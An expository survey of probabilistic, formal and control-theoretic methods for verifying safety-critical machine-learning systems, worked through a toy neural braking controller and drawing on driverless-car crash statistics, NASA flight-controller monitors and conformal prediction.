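# Probabilistic, formal and control-theoretic methods for verifying the safety of machine learning, and how their use has changed

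## What verifying a learned component requires

Verifying machine learning means showing that a system with a learned component meets its requirements, including those that forbid certain behaviour. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, a function that passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the output. Engineers use such networks in driver assistance, aircraft collision avoidance and medical image analysis, where a wrong output can injure someone.

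Three families of methods dominate the proposals for showing that these systems are safe. Probabilistic methods estimate or bound either the chance of failure, using samples, or the uncertainty of a single prediction. Formal methods prove that a statement about the component holds for every input in a stated set. Control-theoretic methods show that a system changing over time stays stable or within safe states, or they force it to. The three families support different kinds of claim, and each kind requires the engineer to provide something different before the work can start.

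### Safety, verification and testing

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review written alongside workshops with Swedish vehicle makers, takes its definition of safety from an engineering standard: freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or of damage to people's health. This definition allows some risk and applies to the whole system. A car may therefore be safe even if its network occasionally misses a pedestrian, as long as something else stops the car in time. It may also be dangerous even if the network is flawless.

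Verification needs a specification, a precise statement of what the component or system must do or must never do. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification. Verification checks the system against the specification, while validation, in the strict sense, checks whether the specification captures what people need. People use these terms loosely, though, and Corso and colleagues apply "safety validation" to the whole process of ensuring that a system operates correctly and safely in its environment.

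Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and looks for failures. One failing input shows that the specification does not hold, but even a thousand passing inputs do not rule out a failure on an input that nobody tried. Testing also requires knowing the correct output. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines an inference error as a deviation between the model's output and the expected outcome for a given input, and points out that the labelled data that supply the expected outcomes are expensive.

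Robustness is the degree to which a component works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Reliability is the probability that it performs its functions without failing for a given period in specified environments.

### A braking controller

A small example shows how the methods differ. A vehicle drives straight at a wall x metres away. Every 0.5 seconds, a network reads x and sets the speed in metres per second, and the vehicle holds that speed until the next reading.

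The network has two neurons. Both use the function ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The commanded speed is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 10)

Between 0 and 10 metres the second term is zero and the speed equals the distance, so that at 4 metres the vehicle moves at 4 metres per second. Beyond 10 metres the two terms grow together and the speed stays at 10. After each half-second the new distance is

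x_next = x − 0.5·f(x)

and the vehicle is safe as long as x ≥ 0. Starting from 20 metres, the distances run 15, 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on.

In a harder variant, the sensor reports x + e instead of the true distance x, where the error e can change at each reading but never exceeds 1 metre in either direction (|e| ≤ 1). The network then commands f(x + e), and the new distance is x − 0.5·f(x + e).

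### Why reading the code and covering it say little

Reading the code of ordinary software provides serious evidence, because a programmer wrote down the rules and a reviewer can follow them. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how aircraft makers traditionally verify their software through reviews and massive test campaigns, at more than half the cost of developing it. They have since added automatic analysers, including Astrée, which checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors such as arithmetic overflow. The same check on the code that runs a neural network could show that the arithmetic never overflows, but not that the speed the network outputs is sensible.

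Engineers construct traditional software deductively, by writing the rules as code, whereas machine learning generates the rules inductively from data (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*). A reviewer who opens a learned component's program finds generic multiplication and addition, because the behaviour is in the weights. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined the 34 techniques that this road-vehicle safety standard lists for single software units and found that about 40% do not apply to a learned component. For instance, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a network. The walk-through, in which engineers read through the code, would need adapting. Techniques that treat the component as a closed box, such as trying values at the boundaries of the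 input range, carry over unchanged.

Code coverage, the share of a program that a set of tests has executed, works less well for neural networks. Stricter versions also require the tests to exercise every condition that contributes to a decision. Coverage makes sense for a program with many branches, because tests can't reveal a bug in a branch they never enter. But a network's code mostly runs from top to bottom for every input, so a few tests can execute nearly all of it. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that ten randomly picked inputs gave 100% line coverage on each of 15 networks, and that a single input was enough for most of them. On the three networks that steered cars, those ten inputs activated less than 4% of the neurons. The paper also describes a road image on which a driving network correctly turned left, and a slightly darker copy on which it turned right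 and into the guardrail.

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement, defined as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. The braking controller shows that this is a weak substitute. A single test at 20 metres runs every line of the code and activates both neurons (with a threshold of zero), so both measures are 100% even though no test has used a distance below 10 metres, where the vehicle has to slow down.

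Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, most of which assume that tests with higher coverage are more likely to expose errors. Recent evidence for that assumption is weak. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading criterion, which measures how the neurons in a layer vary together. They found that it violates the basic principles that adding a test should never lower the score and that the order of the tests should not matter. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried several criteria on language models and found that erroneous inputs raised coverage by only 0.32% more than noisy inputs did. Coverage did follow the variety of a test set in most of their configurations (26 of 33 on one measure, 30 of 33 on another), so it may help a tester notice that the tests are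 all alike, though this is much less useful than finding failures.

The training data also cannot replace a specification. Salay and colleagues note that a training set is necessarily incomplete, and that good performance on it mostly confirms that training worked. So the engineer has to state separately what the component should do, then decide what kind of claim to make about the component.

### Three kinds of claim

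The strongest statement about a network on its own is a universal claim. For every input x in a set X, the output meets a condition Y:

∀x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls the part about inputs the precondition and the part about outputs the postcondition. How the network arrives at its answer plays no role in either. For the braking controller, "the next half-second must not carry the vehicle through the wall" means x − 0.5·f(x) ≥ 0, which is the same as f(x) ≤ 2x. If the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, runs from 0 to 50 metres, the claim becomes

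∀x ∈ [0, 50]: f(x) ≤ 2x

and with the faulty sensor it becomes f(x + e) ≤ 2x for every such x and every e between −1 and 1. It is often convenient to fold the condition into a single number, a step that also appears in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025). Here that number is the margin 2x − f(x), which must never drop below zero.

A single input that breaks the condition refutes a universal claim. Failing to find such an input does not prove the claim, as *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the report on a contest between verification tools, states explicitly. Proving the claim requires an argument that covers every input in X.

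A universal claim requires a mathematical specification, and for many tasks writing one is the hard part. Salay and colleagues suspect that there is no complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. Partial ones exist. For example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so a checker can reject detections of anything taller. Researchers also use a narrower specification, which requires that no small change to the pixels of a given photograph alters the network's classification. This is precise and easy to write down, but it covers only slight variations of that photograph and doesn't establish whether the network recognises pedestrians in general.

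*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) defines a weaker form of the universal claim, called a quantitative property, in which the condition holds on at least a share p of X, measured by volume. This claim still has to be proved. The share is not necessarily the probability that the condition holds in use, because volume takes no account of how often an input occurs. For example, the last metre before the wall makes up 2% of the range from 0 to 50 metres, but every stop at the wall ends there.

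A statistical claim does take account of it. Suppose that inputs arise in operation according to some probability distribution D. The claim is that the probability of a violation is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ:

Pr over x drawn from D [f(x) violates the specification] ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − δ

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the engineer claims that at most one input in a thousand leads to a violation, based on a procedure that would wrongly approve a worse component at most 5% of the time. Even if the claim is true, some failures remain possible, because a finite sample can't rule out rare ones.

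The engineer now has to supply representative samples, meaning inputs drawn from the distribution the system will meet in use. For the braking controller, these would be distances and sensor errors recorded on real approaches, in the proportions in which they occur. In exchange, the specification can be less explicit, because the calculation needs only a yes or no for each sample. A person can say whether a photograph contains a pedestrian without being able to write down the rule. Salay and colleagues warn that the guarantee applies to the estimate of the error rate, and that even a perfect estimate may differ from the error rate a particular system has over a finite run of inputs. They also observe that safety-critical cases tend to be rare in the input space, so a representative sample may contain hardly any of them.

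Simulation can supply samples where driving cannot, but only with a further assumption. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* separates three goals for a tester who feeds disturbances into a simulator: finding any sequence of disturbances that causes a failure, finding the most likely such sequence, and estimating the probability of failure. In the braking example, a disturbance sequence is a list of sensor errors, one per reading. The tester can find a sequence that causes a crash without knowing how likely it is, but estimating the probability of a crash requires a model of how often each sequence occurs, and an error in that model carries over into the estimate.

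Both claims so far treat inputs one at a time. A controller's outputs change its later inputs, because the speed it commands now determines the distance it reads next. Engineers call the controller together with the physical system it acts on a closed loop. An invariance claim is about the whole history of that loop. If the system starts in a safe set S, it stays there:

x_0 ∈ S ⇒ x_t ∈ S for every step t ≥ 0

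For the vehicle, S is the set of distances x ≥ 0. If one step from any state in S always lands in S, then every later step does too, so the invariance claim here would follow from a universal claim about a single step, f(x) ≤ 2x for every x ≥ 0. In most real systems, some states that are not yet failures lead unavoidably to failure. A car two metres from a wall and heading towards it at 30 metres per second has not crashed yet, but no command can prevent the crash, so the engineer has to find a smaller set S that leaves out such states.

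An invariance claim requires a model of the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the command. In the braking example that rule is x_next = x − 0.5·f(x), which lets the vehicle drop from 10 metres per second to 5 instantly. Real brakes take time, and the road may be wet. Urban and Miné note that model checking, which exhaustively searches the states of a simplified model, gives guarantees that hold for the model and not for the original system. A proof about the braking rule would likewise not establish how a heavier vehicle behaves on ice.

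### Challenges and solutions as the 2018 review sorted them

Borg and colleagues needed categories for the challenges and proposed solutions in the research literature. They tried two existing schemes, but neither covered the papers they were reviewing, so they built their own from those papers, with seven kinds of challenge. The right-hand column applies each kind to the braking controller.

| Challenge | Meaning | In the braking example |
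|---|---|---|
| State-space explosion | The input space is very large | A camera replaces one distance reading with a vast number of pixel values |
| Robustness | The system must cope with invalid inputs or stressful conditions | The sensor error e |
| Systems engineering | Learned and conventional components must work together | The commanded speed has to reach ordinary brake software in time |
| Transparency | The learned component is a black box | Two neurons are readable, millions of weights are not |
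| Requirements specification | It is hard to state what the learned behaviour should be | Whether stopping a centimetre from the wall is acceptable |
| Test specification | It is hard to design test cases, for example when outputs vary from run to run | Which distances to try, and which speeds count as correct |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone may set out to cause a failure | A tampered sensor makes the wall seem farther away |

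Their five kinds of solution include the three families and two others.

| Solution | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Formal methods | Mathematical proof that some specification holds |
| Control theory | Checks on how a system behaves as it learns, with tools from automatic control and from research on systems that adapt themselves |
| Probabilistic methods | Use of statistics, for example to work out how uncertain an output is, to put a confidence interval around a result or to apply Bayesian reasoning |
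| Test-case design | Creation of effective tests, for example with genetic algorithms or procedurally generated scenes |
| Process guidelines | Guidance for the work itself, such as how to collect training data or plan the testing |

Roughly, formal methods aim at universal claims, probabilistic methods at statistical claims and control theory at invariance claims, but the categories overlap. A proof that a network keeps a vehicle inside a safe set belongs to both formal methods and control theory, which matters when counting papers per category. The review's wording for control theory, "learning behavior", is also narrower than current usage, probably because many of the older papers dealt with neural flight controllers that kept adapting during flight. Test-case design can refute any of the three kinds of claim by producing a failure, but it can't establish any of them without a statistical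 argument about how the tests were chosen.

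## Estimating failure rates from tests and operation

The simplest way to support a statistical claim is to run many tests and see no failures. Suppose that every test fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The system then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of passes is unlikely, so the tester looks for the values of p that would make such a run happen at most 5% of the time:

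(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. Showing that p ≤ 10⁻⁴ at this confidence level takes 29,956 tests with no failures.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below it. The bound also applies to the long-run failure rate rather than to any single prediction, which methods such as conformal prediction address.

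In each random test of the braking controller with the faulty sensor, the distance to the wall x is drawn uniformly from 0 to 20 metres and the sensor error e uniformly from −1 to 1. Close to the wall, the vehicle moves 0.5·(x + e) in one step and ends up 0.5·(x − e) from the wall, so it goes through the wall exactly when x is less than e. The error is positive half the time, and a positive error exceeds x with probability e/20, which averages 1/40. One step therefore fails with probability 1/80. The probability that 100 random tests find no failures is (79/80)^100, or 28%. A tester who saw no failures in those 100 tests could correctly claim that p is at most 3%, and might stop testing. It takes 239 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

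### The infeasibility argument

The 3/n rule makes moderate targets cheap and strict ones impossible.

| Failure rate to rule out | Example | Failure-free evidence needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per flight hour | Limit for a minor failure on an aircraft | About 3,000 hours |
| 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile | Deaths per mile with human drivers, US, 2013 | 275 million miles |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | A very strict target for one system | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

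Two papers from 1993, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, are usually cited for the infeasibility argument, which holds that some systems have to be so reliable that no realistic amount of failure-free testing could give enough confidence in them. The figure of 275 million miles comes from a 2016 study for RAND, a research organisation, in which Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars.

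That figure also assumes that nobody dies during the test. Zhao and colleagues give RAND's result for a more realistic case, in which deaths do occur and the developer wants to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. That would take about 5 billion miles of driving.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to testing with no other information. To get around it, people have proposed adding evidence from before the tests, tests that concentrate on dangerous cases, and data from vehicles already in service.

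### Adding evidence from before the tests

Bayesian inference treats the failure rate p as uncertain. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a weight to each possible value of p. The assessor then multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed results at that value and rescales the weights to add up to one. If the system passes all n tests, the multiplier is (1 − p)^n, so high failure rates lose weight fastest.

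With no failures in the data, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, requires exactly one fewer test than the classical calculation. A more favourable prior requires far fewer, but Zhao and colleagues point out that assessors often choose a complete distribution for mathematical convenience, which adds assumptions the assessors can't justify.

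Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a few beliefs, for example a probability θ that the failure rate meets an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest final confidence. If the assessor wants to show that the rate is at most b, where b is above ε, and sees no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. The confidence that the rate is at most b is then at least

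θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Zhao and colleagues set b to the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and the goal, ε, to a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than b. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, more than RAND's 275 million.

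The prior does reduce the miles needed, but it also supplies most of the 95% confidence, and the miles only raise it from 90%. So the argument depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem with no learned component, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify that by conventional means. They would also want a record of how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of faults. The statistical argument therefore works if someone has already done good engineering on the rest of the car. It is much harder to see how anyone could justify 90% for a large neural network on its own.

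The method also cannot support a claim better than ε, however many miles are driven without failure, because the stated beliefs give no reason to trust one. If 43 people die during the test, the same assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 79 billion miles to support a claim that needs 5 billion under RAND's calculation.

### Concentrating on rare failures

A simulator lets the tester choose which cases to run. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that produces more failures than the real distribution D. To correct for the difference, it weights each failure by D(x)/q(x), the ratio of how often the input x occurs in reality to how often the tester draws it, and counts each pass as zero. The average over all n tests is the estimated failure probability.

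For the braking controller, failures happen only within a metre of the wall, so the tester can draw x from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 20. One step in four now fails. The real distribution puts a twentieth of its probability on that range, so each failure has weight 1/20, and 1/4 × 1/20 gives 1/80 again. A hundred such tests estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 2,600 ordinary ones.

However, the tester has to know roughly where the failures are. If the controller also failed at 15 metres, a tester who sampled only from the last metre would miss those failures, and the estimate would be too low with nothing in the results to show it. Giving every input that can really occur some chance of being sampled means that no failure is impossible to find, though the tests may still miss failures in rarely sampled regions.

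Subset simulation needs less knowledge in advance. It splits a rare failure into a series of more common events, each contained in the one before, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. In the braking example, one step in ten leaves the vehicle less than a metre from the wall, or beyond it. Of those steps, one in eight takes the vehicle through the wall, so the failure probability is 1/10 × 1/8, or 1/80. To estimate the second number, the tester makes small random changes to the sampled cases that came within a metre and keeps only the changed cases that still come that close. With six stages at 1/10 each, a few thousand simulations can estimate a failure probability of one in a million, where plain random testing would need many millions. The method relies on the measure of closeness leading towards the failure, so it works badly when the failure is sudden, as when a network misreads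 one unusual sign but reads all similar signs correctly.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that researchers have applied importance sampling to complete driving systems, and that such approaches typically need a validated simulator or similarly detailed inputs. This requirement is the main weakness of accelerated testing as a reply to the infeasibility argument. Accelerated testing needs far fewer simulations, but someone still has to show that the simulator gets the rare cases right, and the real data for checking this are also rare.

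### Checking whole runs and the worst outcomes

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a whole run of a closed loop satisfies a property. The engineer writes the property in a formal notation, for example "the distance never falls below zero during the first twenty readings". A simulator then produces random runs, and a program checks each one. To estimate the probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs:

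n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this requires 18,445 runs, however large the network is, whereas ordinary model checking gets harder as the number of states grows. The result is only an estimate, however, and an error of 0.01 is too large for estimating a failure probability of one in a million. Engineers can reduce the number of runs by checking the results after each run and stopping once they clearly favour one answer.

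Over whole runs, the braking controller always ends up driving the vehicle into the wall if the readings continue. Starting from 20 metres, with a fresh random error at each reading, the vehicle can't reach the wall in the first five readings. After that it soon comes within a metre and stays there, and every further pair of readings has at least a one-in-eight chance of carrying it into the wall. The figure of 1/80 was correct for a step from a random distance, but in a run the vehicle spends most of its time at distances where the controller fails.

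A failure probability also leaves out how bad the failures are. Tail-risk methods from finance describe the worst outcomes. The value at risk is a threshold chosen so that only a given share of outcomes are worse, and the conditional value at risk is the average outcome within that share. For steps from a random distance, the worst tenth leave the vehicle less than a metre from the wall or beyond it. On average they end a little under half a metre short of the wall, which sounds safe even though one in eight of them goes through it. The worst 1/80 of all steps end 17 centimetres beyond the wall on average and 50 centimetres at most. At the speeds involved this is a bump, which matters for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

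The tester estimates these quantities from samples and adds a margin for sampling error. For the conditional value at risk, a guaranteed margin requires some limit on how bad an outcome can be, since one unseen disaster could greatly change the average. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) lists risk verification as a category of formal methods, even though the guarantee is statistical.

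### What driverless fleets have shown

Vehicles in service provide evidence that simulators cannot. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal for using this evidence, in which a developer starts with limited operation to keep the early risk small and expands it as the vehicles accumulate safe miles.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has published the most extensive data of this kind. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The last column below shows Waymo's rates multiplied by its mileage.

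| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 |

With 180 injury crashes, chance variation is about 15% in either direction, which is small compared with a more than fivefold difference. There were only three serious crashes, but the upper end of a 95% interval around three is just under nine, well below the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The main source of doubt for these outcomes is now whether the human benchmark is fair, rather than the number of miles.

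Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would drop from 82% to about 74%. Critics mentioned in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, done in collaboration with Waymo, which found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than for recent cars with modern driver assistance and 92% fewer than for all cars.

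Empty cars are another problem for the injury figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be injured. The airbag figures are probably less sensitive to this, and they show the same 82% reduction.

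The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, reviewed the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. IIHS could not calculate rates for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The evidence therefore applies only to Waymo's cars in certain cities.

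For deaths, the fleet has still not driven far enough. It has almost reached RAND's 275 million miles, but a record with no deaths at all would only just bring the upper bound down to 1.10 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. And the record does include a death. A local news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died after another car hit him. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault. Counting this one death and no others raises the upper bound to 1.75, above the human range. This doesn't suggest that the cars are more dangerous than people, only that the number of deaths cannot settle the question yet. (The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it would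 be a poor benchmark even with more miles.)

Results for single cities have the same problem. Waymo reported in an earlier update that its cars had been in no serious crashes in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have none there 30% of the time. By June 2026 the expected number had grown to about 1.9 and there had still been no serious crashes, which would happen 15% of the time with such a fleet.

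### Independent tests, the right conditions and an unchanged system

All of these calculations rely on assumptions about how the tests relate to each other and to future use. Camera images often aren't independent, because consecutive ones look alike. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) considers an aircraft braking system in which a network looks for no-entry signs at an airport. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 consecutive images. If the network misses each image independently with a 10% probability, the system overlooks about 5 signs in 100,000, well within the target limit of 20. But if whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12, the system overlooks one sign in ten.

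Pai assumes independent images when setting the requirement for the network, but states that this assumption does not hold for real image sequences, so engineers cannot use it to verify the finished system. He calculates that estimating the network's error rate to within 0.012, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being further off, takes 26,393 independent samples. A tester who used 26,393 images from a few hundred approaches would have far less evidence than that many independent samples would provide.

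To allow for dependence, the tester can count a whole approach as one test, as statistical model checking does with its runs, but this leaves fewer tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, instead add a second unknown to the conservative Bayesian calculation: the probability that a run fails if the previous one did.

The measured failure rate depends just as much on the test conditions. The same braking controller fails on 1 step in 80 if x is uniform between 0 and 20 metres, 1 in 200 if the range extends to 50 metres, and 1 in 8 if it stops at 2 metres. For the same reason, Waymo's record does not apply to conditions it leaves out. The cities it covers have no appreciable snowfall, and in May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to fix how the cars handle construction sites.

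Even data from the right conditions can mislead if the log lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record four errors without separating the two kinds. They find that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such data even when they try to be cautious. Sorting the errors also takes work. When the car brakes and the outcome is safe, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether it needed to brake.

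Finally, developers keep changing the system. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing a new version needs after the old one has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for their 95% claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if the assessor is 80% certain, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version needed. The same numbers apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city.

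Waymo assesses each software release before putting it on the road, so its 271 million miles come from many versions. At the present rate of about 4 million miles a week, one version would need well over a year to drive 275 million. The long-run average has been steady: *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to today's 82%. But an average over many versions could hide one bad release. If an update tripled the injury rate, the fleet would go from about three injury crashes a week to eight, and the company would probably notice within weeks. If it tripled only the rate of serious crashes, they would go from one every five or six months to one every two months, and it could take most of a year to distinguish this from chance.

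## Statistical guarantees for individual predictions

A failure rate of 1 in 80 describes many steps together, so a braking controller can't use it to judge how far to trust a single sensor reading. If the sensor shows 3 metres, it is more useful to know that the true distance lies between, for example, 2.05 and 3.95 metres. In the early 2000s, NASA researchers were already attaching statements of this kind to the output of a network in a controller meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable.

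### Confidence monitors for neural flight controllers

The aircraft was a modified F-15 jet. Its controller combined the pilot's stick commands with readings of airspeed, angle of attack and altitude, and used a model of the aircraft to work out how to move the control surfaces. If a surface broke, the model no longer matched the aircraft, and the aircraft's response differed from the intended one. A neural network learned during operation to add a correction that reduced this difference.

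Because the network kept changing, ground tests could not establish how good its corrections would be after a future failure. *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* (Gupta and Schumann, 2004) presented a program that calculates an error bar around the network's output while the network learns. The calculation is Bayesian and treats the network's weights as uncertain. The error bar is narrow if all the settings of the weights that fit the training data so far give nearly the same output.

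For a network whose output is a weighted sum of terms φ computed from the inputs, the textbook version of this calculation is short. Let C hold the variances and covariances of the weights, and let s² be the variance of the noise in the data. The output then has variance

v = φᵀCφ + s²

and, if the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% band is the output plus or minus 1.96·√v.

Engineers saw the result as a curve of the network's output with a band around it. Gupta and Schumann show three simulated runs. In the first, nothing breaks, and the band widens a little after a pilot command and narrows again as the network adapts. In the other two, a control surface sticks 1.5 seconds into the run, and both the corrections and the band become much larger. In the run closest to the limit of stability, the output oscillates widely with very low confidence.

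A year later, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues repeated the exercise on NASA's F-15 simulator, at 20,000 feet and three quarters of the speed of sound. They simulated the failure of one canard, a small movable surface in front of the wing, while the pilot moved the stick back and forth. The band widened sharply after the failure, then became much narrower over the following commands. They took this narrowing as a sign that the network was adapting.

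Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, suggest using the monitor's output as a signal to stop or restart learning. They say the monitor's main weakness is that it cannot show whether a network has found the best weights or has settled on weights that are better than all similar ones but worse than some very different ones, because the band would be narrow in both cases.

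The aircraft results are weaker evidence than the simulations. Jacklin (2006), in the slides *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, reports an F-15 test with a 2-degree failure of the left stabilator, a movable tail surface. The monitor showed high confidence in the pitch axis while the control errors were small, as it should, but a monitor that always showed high confidence would have done the same. The simulated run near the stability limit is better evidence because the monitor reacted to a real problem. None of these tests measured how often the correct value fell inside the 95% band, so they don't establish that it did so 95% of the time.

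Confidence in the network's output also does not establish how the aircraft will behave. In separate simulations, Gupta and colleagues found that the network noticeably reduced the jolt after some canard failures but made essentially no difference after others.

### Calibration

A component is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. To check this for a classifier, a tester takes the predictions it made on held-out data with about 95% confidence and counts how many are right. If only 88% are right, the classifier is overconfident at that level. The tester repeats the count at other confidence levels and can average the gaps between confidence and accuracy into a single number.

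A common repair, temperature scaling, divides the network's final scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. If one of two classes scores 3 points more than the other, its probability is 95%. With T = 1.5, the gap shrinks to 2 points and the probability to 88%. The winning class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The tester chooses T using held-out data. A single constant can't correct a network that is overconfident on some kinds of input and underconfident on others.

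The flight monitor assumes a normal distribution, which can make the error band too wide or too narrow. The braking sensor's error is uniform between −1 and 1 metre, with a standard deviation of 0.58, so the normal formula gives a band of ±1.13 metres, wider than needed to cover every possible error. If the sensor were exact in 92% of readings and wrong by a whole metre in the other 8%, the formula would give ±0.55 metres, too narrow to cover any of the one-metre errors. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by setting the band's width directly from recorded errors.

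### Conformal prediction

A braking sensor reports a distance r = x + e, where x is the true distance and e is the measurement error. An engineer wants an interval around r that contains x with 95% probability.

1. Choose a score that measures how wrong a prediction is. Here it is the absolute error, |r − x|.
2. Collect a calibration set that played no part in building the component. The engineer takes one reading from each of 99 approaches and measures the true distance separately, which gives 99 scores.
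3. Sort the scores and take the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of scores, α is the accepted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k = 95. Call the 95th smallest score q.
4. For each new reading, report the interval from r − q to r + q.

The coverage statement is

Pr(r − q ≤ x ≤ r + q) ≥ 1 − α

The proof only requires ranking the scores. If nothing distinguishes the new reading from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. It is at most q exactly when it is in one of the first 95 positions, so the interval contains the true distance with probability 95/100. This holds for any distribution of errors and any predictor, although a bad predictor will give wide intervals.

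For the uniform sensor error, q is about 0.95 metres. A cautious controller can use the lower end of the interval and set the speed to f(r − q). It then goes through the wall in about 1 random step in 32,000, compared with 1 in 80 before. If an engineer knew that the error never exceeds 1 metre, the controller could subtract the full metre and never hit the wall. Conformal prediction is useful when nobody knows such a limit, as is usual with a camera and a large network.

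For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. The method then returns a set of classes. If the set contains both "pedestrian" and "signpost", the rest of the system can treat the object as ambiguous, and the controller can slow down whichever it is.

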